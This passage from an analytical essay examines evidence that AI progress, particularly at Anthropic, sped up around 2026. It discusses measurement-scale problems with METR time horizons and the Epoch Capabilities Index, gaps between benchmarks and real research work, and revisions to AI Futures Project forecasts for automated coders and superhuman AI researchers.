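The evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular cause. The AECI scores, the public ECI scores and METR's wider review all support a speed-up since late 2025, though they are not fully independent. The evidence on how much AI contributed to the speed-up consists of METR's judgement, a range of staff opinions and indirect measures such as code output. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training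 on its own, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. AI could still have sped up the work considerably by helping people with coding and experiments. Mowshowitz reports that the assessment led many people to expect advanced AI sooner.

### Data that could separate the explanations

More AECI scores for models about the same size as Mythos Preview would show how fast capabilities are growing without the effect of a new size class. Growth of about 14 points over a year would favour a one-off jump, while growth of about 29 points would favour a lasting change in slope. Another large jump when Anthropic next increases model size would suggest that some of the growth that looks steady comes in steps.

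Other companies' results would help identify the cause. If coding agents are responsible, companies with equally capable agents should also speed up, after a delay for training new models. If Anthropic was only catching up on reinforcement learning, its growth should stay near the new rate, and OpenAI should show no second speed-up. If Anthropic's growth rate rose again soon after it deployed much better agents internally, that would count against the catch-up explanation, especially if compute and staff were growing no faster than before.

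Staff growth should be considered separately, because new researchers add to progress whether or not AI helps them. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Anthropic could make the effect of this growth easier to assess by publishing yearly figures for staff, compute and algorithmic progress, even if it kept its methods secret. Randomised trials in which some researchers work without the newest internal model would measure AI's effect on their output more directly, though the results would still have to be converted into an estimate of the pace of progress.

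## Whether the measuring scale can create or hide an inflection point

AI progress has sped up if models gained more in the past year than in the year before. Comparing those gains requires an interval scale, on which equal distances stand for equal gains. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Gregory Lewis, a researcher working with Forethought, argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no such scale, and that claims of acceleration therefore depend on the choice of chart more than people realise. If Lewis is right, the objection applies to every statistical test for a change in trend, however carefully researchers run it.

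Benchmark scores mostly just rank models. A model that solves 60% of a maths test is probably better at maths than one that solves 40%, but it isn't necessarily 50% better. Its lead may also differ in size from the 40% model's lead over one that solves 20%, because the questions that separate the top two may be much harder than those that separate the bottom two.

The table shows six imaginary models, released six months apart, whose scores rise by ten points from one model to the next. The other columns rescale the same scores without changing the order of the models.

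| Model | Score | Points above 30 count double | Score squared, divided by 10 | Log₂ of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 160 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 250 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 60 | 90 | 360 | 5.9 |
| Shape | Straight line | Corner at model 3 | Steady acceleration | Slowdown |

A test for a break would find none in the raw scores and a perfect slope change in the next column. Someone who thinks the harder questions should count double has a reason to prefer that column, but the scores alone don't determine which column is better.

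Lewis argues that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also has this problem, even though it infers the difficulty of each benchmark. Its intervals depend on Epoch AI's assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, a researcher can still rank the models but can't measure the gaps between them. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test's designers set the scale that way.

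### What equal intervals are needed for

Some claims about pace hold on any scale that ranks models in the same order. If one company's models took 12 months to get from GPT-5's level to Claude Fable 5's and another company's took six, the second company covered that range faster on every such scale. The date on which a model first passes a given level doesn't change either. Claims about the leading models' pace depend more on the choice of scale, because each year these models cover a range that no model has covered before.

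A forecaster can also defend a scale on practical grounds. If progress has followed a straight line on it for five years, the scale has been useful for prediction, whether or not its units are equal in any deeper sense. A bend then means that the trend no longer holds. This might be because the models changed or because the test did, for instance if its newer questions are spaced differently in difficulty from its older ones.

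Lewis suspects this happened in 2024. Benchmarks released from that year on tend to have slopes about 1.5 times as steep in Epoch AI's fit, so a given gain in capability moves their scores further. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at the same time. METR's task set also combines different kinds of tasks. About a quarter are very short tasks that METR wrote to measure early models, and the trend in raw scores bends upward roughly where models run out of those and move on to the longer ones. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI's method fits a separate slope for each benchmark, which should remove part of the effect.

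### When several measures agree

In Epoch AI's April comparison, the speed-up appeared on three measures built in different ways: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. This is the best evidence that the scale did not create it, because unrelated scales would be unlikely to have the same distortion in the same year.

Agreement among the three scales is stronger evidence of a real speed-up if their errors are independent. Suppose a real speed-up would show on all three, and each has a 20% chance of showing a speed-up when there is none. If the errors are independent, the chance of three false signals is 0.8%, so agreement is 125 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one. If a single flaw affects all three scales, the chance of three false signals is 20%, so agreement is only five times as likely with a real speed-up.

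The true figure is probably nearer to five, since all three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI warned. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, criticised reading METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of human knowledge work. In a later exchange on Transformer, Witkin responded to the point that time horizons also rise on other benchmarks. He said that those benchmarks often rely on annotators' guesses of how long a task takes, that they are no more realistic than METR's, and that companies fine-tune their models to do well on them.

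Another reply is that some units, such as money, have a meaning outside the test. Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad option, because the price people pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them. But total revenue can accelerate while each company's growth rate stays the same, as in the earlier example of two companies. Revenue also depends on prices, products and how quickly customers change their habits, so it can show an inflection point years after capability does, or without any change in capability.

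Human time is the other obvious unit. It has a true zero, and a four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour one. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Lewis points out that if equal amounts of human time were equal amounts of capability, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

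Few people believe that equal additions of human time are equal steps for an AI, as a linear axis implies, which is one reason to plot time horizons on a log axis. Using a log axis means assuming instead that equal multiples of human time are equal steps, which researchers can check against data.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

In METR's formula, a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the log of the time humans take to complete it. Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that could only go up and fitted it to the data. The curve was close to straight over most of the range, apart from the nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes described earlier.

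To test whether the curve was an improvement, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the 79 task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions of their method beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the old and new fits are nearly the same.

Steady progress can look like an acceleration if the scale includes a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder. Suppose capability rises steadily, at a rate that normally doubles the time horizon every seven months, but each doubling between two and 30 minutes takes only a quarter of the usual gain in capability. The time horizon would then double four times as fast in that range.

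| Stretch of human time | Doublings | Months to cross it | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds to 2 minutes | 3 | 21 | 7 months |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 7 | 1.75 months |
| 30 minutes to 8 hours | 4 | 28 | 7 months |

Anyone measuring growth during the middle stretch would have reported a fourfold speed-up. Afterwards, growth returns to the old rate on a line about eight times as high. The flat stretch has therefore shifted the level, but it cannot change the slope permanently, so it doesn't explain why horizons kept growing fast after they passed half an hour.

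Another result gives reason to doubt that this explains the bend in METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from its results on all the tasks, without converting it into minutes. Once they adjusted the zero point and the unit, these estimates matched the logs of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons matched METR's figures less closely. METR's straight-line formula uses every task a model attempted, so the flat stretch mostly doesn't make its horizons rise faster.

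METR's chart may therefore show ability better than it shows time horizons. Correcting the formula changes what a ten-minute horizon means but leaves the apparent speed-up of 2024 roughly unchanged. Lewis would still object that ability here means the odds of solving METR's tasks, and that equal steps in those odds may not be equal steps in anything else. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they assume for their analysis that the tasks represent real software work.

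They are more worried about the future, because difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the log of human time for tasks longer than those METR has. Progress would appear to accelerate suddenly if difficulty levelled off again beyond 30 hours, and to stall if it rose steeply.

The shape of the trend stays uncertain even with a fixed axis. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's data from January 2026. The curves fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

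### Stable doubling times, uncertain horizons

The human times may also be wrong. METR treats the length of each task as known exactly, although it often comes from a few successful attempts and, for 29% of the 228 tasks, from an expert's judgement. On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that carried this uncertainty through to the final results, which widened the ranges around the horizons by 14%. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons could be off by the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier if there were a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers. Doubling times, however, changed by at most 10%.

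Most of these errors affect all models alike, so they shift the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, it changes the date of any milestone by about five months.

METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the measured trend too shallow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Suppose the testers on 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on one-hour tasks. A typical tester would then need 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks, so growth that METR records as four doublings, from one hour to 16, would really be five. A measured doubling time of seven months would really be 5.6 months. If testers' skill rose steadily with task length, the true trend would be steeper but still straight. Skill would have to change abruptly at some task length to create a false bend.

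The check tests whether METR has measured human time correctly, and it is good evidence against errors in those measurements distorting the scale. It does little to address Lewis's objection, because even perfectly accurate measurements would not show whether each doubling of human time is an equal step for an AI.

### What happens near the top of a task set

A scale also stops working when models reach its end. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) described METR's task set as nearly saturated. The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the fast recent pace.

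The interval is so wide because only the longest tasks still distinguish between strong models. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of at least eight hours in its revised set. If all 31 took people 16 hours, and success fell with length at the rate typical of METR's models, a model with a 30-hour horizon should solve about 20 of them. A model with double that horizon should solve between 24 and 25, or about four more. Chance alone would move the count by two or three.

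Analysts' small decisions also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than earlier models', and some estimates fell by as much as 20%. If only the last point in a one-year trend falls by that amount, three doublings become 2.7, and the doubling time rises from 4.0 months to 4.5. That is enough to create or remove a modest acceleration without any new model.

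METR stopped adding models to the old chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026. Longer tasks are the natural remedy, but they take a lot of specialists' time. If two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, the total is 3,200 hours.

METR switched to a harder set of tasks for the results that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November. Those results included horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them. The update's title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure."

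A doubling time of 3.6 months instead of four is not much evidence of a further speed-up. The 10% difference is about as much as ErnestScribbler's variations in method could produce, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Comparing horizons across the two sets also creates the false appearance of a sharp slowdown. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be little more than one doubling in nine months, but Kinniment and colleagues found rapid growth when they compared models on the same tasks. The apparent slowdown comes from the change in tasks and from a February estimate that could have been wrong by a factor of two or more.

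The update also included tasks that a computer can't easily mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

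Models are improving at this kind of work. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar." These ratings are an example of Lewis's problem. They rank the models without measuring the distance between them, so nobody can tell how large this step was or whether the next one is bigger. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. An inflection point in AI's judgement could therefore occur without appearing on any chart.

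### Benchmark tasks and real work

The day after METR's update, Naam argued that the well-known charts are wrong about real work. Naam converted the best ECI score on 1 September into a time horizon at an 80% success rate and got 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the figure for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google. Those ratios imply that the models could handle tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Corrected forecasts that start from *AI 2027* are no more accurate, since its original curve is too high for both companies by a factor of more than 110.

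The largest ratios exaggerate the gap. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from the ECI, and METR's own measurement of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. On a typical METR curve, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it would be a little under seven hours. Naam also compared the best model from any company with work done using OpenAI's and Google's own models. When Naam matched each company's work with its own model's ECI score, the ratios fell to the 33 and 41 given earlier.

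Part of the remaining gap may come from the 80% figures. METR has warned that its 80% horizons are not fully independent estimates, because a curve with two parameters can't fit the middle and both ends separately. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can even get a shorter 80% horizon. Moss's title puts the error in those horizons at an order of magnitude.

Naam's OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November, and the Google data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI results support Naam's general point. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If both kinds of task take people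 equally long, that difference is as large as the effect of making a METR task 11 times longer. A single time horizon for "research" hides most of this variation.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the success rate used to define the horizon. If a typical task in that group takes 2.8 hours, the 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours for OpenAI's internal work. Naam's matched estimate of 6.6 hours at 80% success corresponds to about 26 hours at 50%. The gap at 50% is then about 11-fold, a third of the gap at 80%.

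Impossible tasks could explain why the gap depends on the success rate, an objection that Naam answers in an addendum. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, or that they haven't described well enough. Suppose this is true of 15% of requests. To succeed at 80% overall, the AI must then complete 94% of the possible ones, and on a typical METR curve it can do that only for tasks a sixteenth as long as its 50% horizon. Starting from OpenAI's 46%, the calculation gives an 80% horizon of 12 or 13 minutes, very close to the figure implied by Naam's ratio. The 15% is only a guess that happens to fit, but the calculation shows that a small share of impossible requests could make an AI look many times weaker at high success rates.

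Familiarity with the code could account for much of the 11-fold gap that remains. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from METR's codebase. If OpenAI's task lengths are based on the speed of researchers who know the company's code, a two-hour task there might take one of METR's testers 20 hours. The benchmark and OpenAI's tasks would then measure similar abilities in different units. Even so, a 27-hour horizon would not mean that a model could replace three days of an employee's work.

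OpenAI had made a bolder claim in September, in an earlier post with the same main title. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures don't contradict this, because the claim didn't include a success rate. A curve drawn through 80% success on 12-minute tasks and 46% on 2.8-hour tasks reaches about 20% at three working days. A system that finishes one in five such tasks is useful when a person can check the results with little effort, and people at OpenAI still choose the priorities and judge the ideas.

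Whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing matters more than its size for detecting an inflection point. If real work stays 33-fold behind, it lags the benchmarks by five doublings, or about 18 months at the current pace, and any bend in the benchmark trend should appear later in real work. If the gap doubles every year, a doubling time of 3.6 months on benchmarks becomes 5.1 months on real work, and a chart of benchmarks will overstate every future gain in real work. Naam believes the gap is growing, based on OpenAI's figures for June to October.

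At METR's pace, growth over those four months would be only about 2.2-fold, and a change in what employees ask for could hide that much. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work and that the agents were succeeding more often. When people hand over harder problems as soon as the AI can manage them, the success rate on tasks of a given length can stay level while the AI improves. A benchmark avoids this by keeping its tasks fixed, but that also means it eventually runs out of tasks that are hard enough.

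## Forecasts move earlier again in 2026

On 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, reversing much of the delay it had added in 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November both thought even the harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), would probably arrive in 2027.

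### What changed in April

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four main reasons the forecasts moved earlier, without saying how much each contributed. They switched to METR's revised time horizons and added three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Largely because of those two changes, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

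A steady-growth calculation gives a rough idea of how much the last two changes matter. It assumes an 80% horizon of one hour in early 2026 and 2,000 hours in a working year.

| Doubling time | Horizon an AC needs | Doublings left | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 69 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 60 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 50 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 44 |

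The shorter doubling time saves 16 to 19 months and the lower requirement saves six to nine. (The AI Futures Project's own dates are earlier than these because its model lets doublings get easier and lets AI speed up research.)

The shorter doubling time only partly reflected new evidence about AI progress. METR's revision had already cut the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, mostly by re-measuring existing models. That accounts for most of the difference between Kokotajlo's old estimate and his new one. He had expected the fast trend to fade, but the new models added evidence that it was continuing. So a good part of April's revision came from better measurement and a new guess that an AC requires less, much as fixes to the model had caused most of the 2025 delay.

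Kokotajlo and colleagues also mentioned the success of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The forecasters gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting automated AI research even sooner. They reasoned that if nobody inside the companies had thought an AC possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

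Greenblatt, who nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, relied more on trying the models himself. In the Redwood Research post, he described AI doing software projects that would take a person months or years, as long as it could easily check its work. An AI can write tests for such a project and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now put the ratio at about 20. He still thought AI had poor judgement on work that is hard to check, and that its judgement there was improving much more slowly.

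### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of 2026. The longest so far was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

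Cotra gave up this forecast on 5 March. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and although she didn't take that number literally, the individual results were hard to dismiss. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With ten months left in the year, she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

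One of her reasons was that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. A one-hour debugging job is difficult to split up, but a team can divide a month-long project into pieces that take each person a few days. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months.

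The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was 27 hours, but METR had changed the tasks. According to Newsroom America, the new set includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and tasks that are more open-ended, while Cotra's 100 hours referred to the kind of task in the old set. If the change in tasks is ignored, her first forecast was nearly perfect and her correction was too high by a factor of almost four.

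Nobody can say what the old task set would have shown, because models could already do nearly all of its tasks. If horizons on it had kept doubling every 3.6 months, as they did on the new set, they would rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 96 hours by the end of December. Starting from Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR measured more precisely, gives about 62 hours. Both figures are well above Cotra's original 80th percentile, so she was probably right to revise upward, though 100 hours may have been a little too high.

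### Forecasting from uplift

By August the AI Futures Project wanted a method that relied less on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon an AC needs. The forecasters preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity they expected to grow exponentially was uplift minus 1. If that quantity doubles every d months, then:

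months until the AC = d × log₂[(uplift at the AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at the AC. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would arrive after 15 months, in November 2027.

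The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings of about two months each. But the second survey was about Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's earlier trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the second survey's date with the date the earlier trend would have reached Mythos Preview's score. This lengthens the interval from seven months to about 12.5 and the doubling time to 3.5 months.

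Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But if they overstate uplift minus 1 by the same proportion each time, the estimated growth rate is still correct. The estimated doubling time would be too short only if the bias grew over time. Kokotajlo nevertheless used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

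A constant bias still distorts the starting point, which turns out to matter more than the destination:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at the AC | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

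The 32x is the full model's median for the AC, and the 4x is the average from Anthropic's staff survey. The 1.04x comes from a METR study whose results were probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated it as roughly the lowest plausible value. Using 1.04x instead of 4x for present uplift changes the date by more than two and a half years. The threshold for the AC is clearer when measured in uplift than in time horizons, but forecasters disagree about how much uplift there is now.

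The other new method used revenue. The leading company's annualized revenue had so far risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecasters extrapolated that trend and guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC. This method is less precise because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

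All three methods gave nearly the same date with Kokotajlo's inputs. He found this reassuring because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But he chose them all based on the same general view of AI progress, and the team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards the answers it already believed. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs.

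The overall AC forecasts in August were still far apart:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland had moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same in 2025, when the model's date was December 2028 and his own was 2030, and he thought his later date had held up better.

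The team also graded *AI 2027* again and estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from roughly 65% in February. Some of that rise came from dropping the mid-2025 benchmarks and the late-2025 computing figures from the list of graded predictions. The AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

All these dates are harder to compare with earlier ones because the forecasters agreed in August to predict what would happen if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Before then, only some of them had been assuming this.

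### Filtering the model on METR's report

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project responded within five days. It took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The 1.7x estimate of AI's contribution depends on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the extra speed. If AI caused only half of it, the estimate would be 1.33x. If the 80% is right but the overall multiple is anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, the range METR would not have found surprising, AI's contribution is between about 1.2x and 2.1x.

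Kokotajlo had the most aggressive forecast in August, and fewer than 4% of his model's runs had AI speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. Each run uses a different combination of inputs and produces its own history of AI progress. To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues left the model and its range of inputs unchanged and kept only the runs in which the AI-driven speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's figure. The median arrival date for the SAR in those runs was February 2027, three months later.

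Filtering runs like this is ordinary conditional probability, and it works well when the observation was fairly likely under the model. Here it discarded more than 96% of the runs. In the remaining runs, several inputs happened to take unusual values together, and nobody chose the inputs with those combinations in mind. These runs also reach 1.7x only through mechanisms in the model, usually because AI is already close to automating research. If Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, none of the remaining runs describes what is happening.

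Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model, under which this result had a 4% chance, and put the other 10% on an account under which it had a 30% chance. Multiplying each confidence by the corresponding chance gives 0.036 and 0.030, so confidence in the model should fall from 90% to 55%. Filtering alone skips this step because it only compares versions of the model, on the assumption that one of them is right.

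A forecaster could also trust the model and doubt the measurement. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 60% of the time if the true AI-driven speed-up were at least 1.7x, and 10% of the time if it were lower. The report would then raise the probability that the true speed-up is at least 1.7x from 4% to only 20%. Anyone who accepts METR's figure must therefore already doubt the model somewhat, which makes it awkward to use the same model to turn the figure into a date.

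The forecasters saw at least part of this problem. They looked for reasons why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusions. They also tried adding a second observation, a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, which is the same as Greenblatt's estimate for the spring. Adding this observation moved the SAR later, because most of the runs that matched November's figure had been accelerating even more steeply.

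An extra sign of acceleration in May should delay the forecast because it implies slower growth between May and November. In uplift-style arithmetic, going from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November means that the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. If the speed-up had been only 1.1x in May, that part would have doubled every 2.1 months. At those rates, going from 1.7x to a fivefold speed-up would take about eight months in the first case and five in the second.

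Simpler methods mostly gave dates between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Model filtered on November alone | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
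| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These don't depend on the model's rarest runs, which makes them a useful check, but they aren't independent of each other, since most rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. The AI Futures Project's authors all concluded that the SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

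### Who had been too slow

Two weeks before METR's report, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

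Todd graded himself too:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
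| Largest AI company's revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

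He traced his early errors to a question that METR's first paper had left open, whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. In early 2025 he couldn't tell, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. Averaging can be the right way to forecast under that uncertainty, even though the result was certain to miss because progress would follow one trend or the other.

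Grading December forecasts in October is bound to make it look as if people underestimated progress. A forecast that AI has already passed counts as too low, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may yet turn out too high. Many of the misses also share a cause, because anyone who expected the old trend to continue would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once.

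Forecasts for 2025 had been more accurate. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also close on RE-Bench, and the only benchmark they greatly underestimated was Cybench, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. Forecasters had therefore not always underestimated progress, and much of the error that Todd found built up in 2026.

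### Sound updating or overreaction

One defence of the swing is that the 2025 delay rested partly on Kokotajlo's prediction that growth in time horizons would fall back towards its long-run average. It didn't, so a forecaster who had moved later for that reason ought to have moved earlier again. Greenblatt and Cotra changed their minds in the spring, months before METR's report. A small revision would also be hard to justify after an event that a forecaster had given less than a 4% chance.

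Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought forecasts had moved in the right direction but late, because the AI companies had been describing their internal pace for months and a forecaster who believed them should have revised then instead of waiting for METR to confirm it. Mowshowitz still put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

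Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings shortly before arguing, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, that people were updating too fast. METR's report contains no evidence on whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Excelling in other fields could require data that is slow to collect. So the forecast of AI that outperforms experts in every field depends much more on the AI Futures Project's assumptions than the SAR forecast does.

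Tadepalli also doubted that AI was helping Anthropic's researchers enough to explain the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had calculated that the help would have to be very large. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and the growth of training compute had not sped up, so doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up good ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

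Tadepalli replied that a sevenfold speed-up would already have strange consequences. Under the assumptions in that post, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. This is because people working in parallel get in each other's way, so one person working seven times as fast is worth about 50 people. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. By the same reasoning, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

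The OpenAI figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because the question allowed for researchers still using GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model. It also describes a different company. But the gap between 1.3x and 12x is far too wide for these differences to explain fully, and people seem less likely to exaggerate when asked what they would trade away than in an informal poll.

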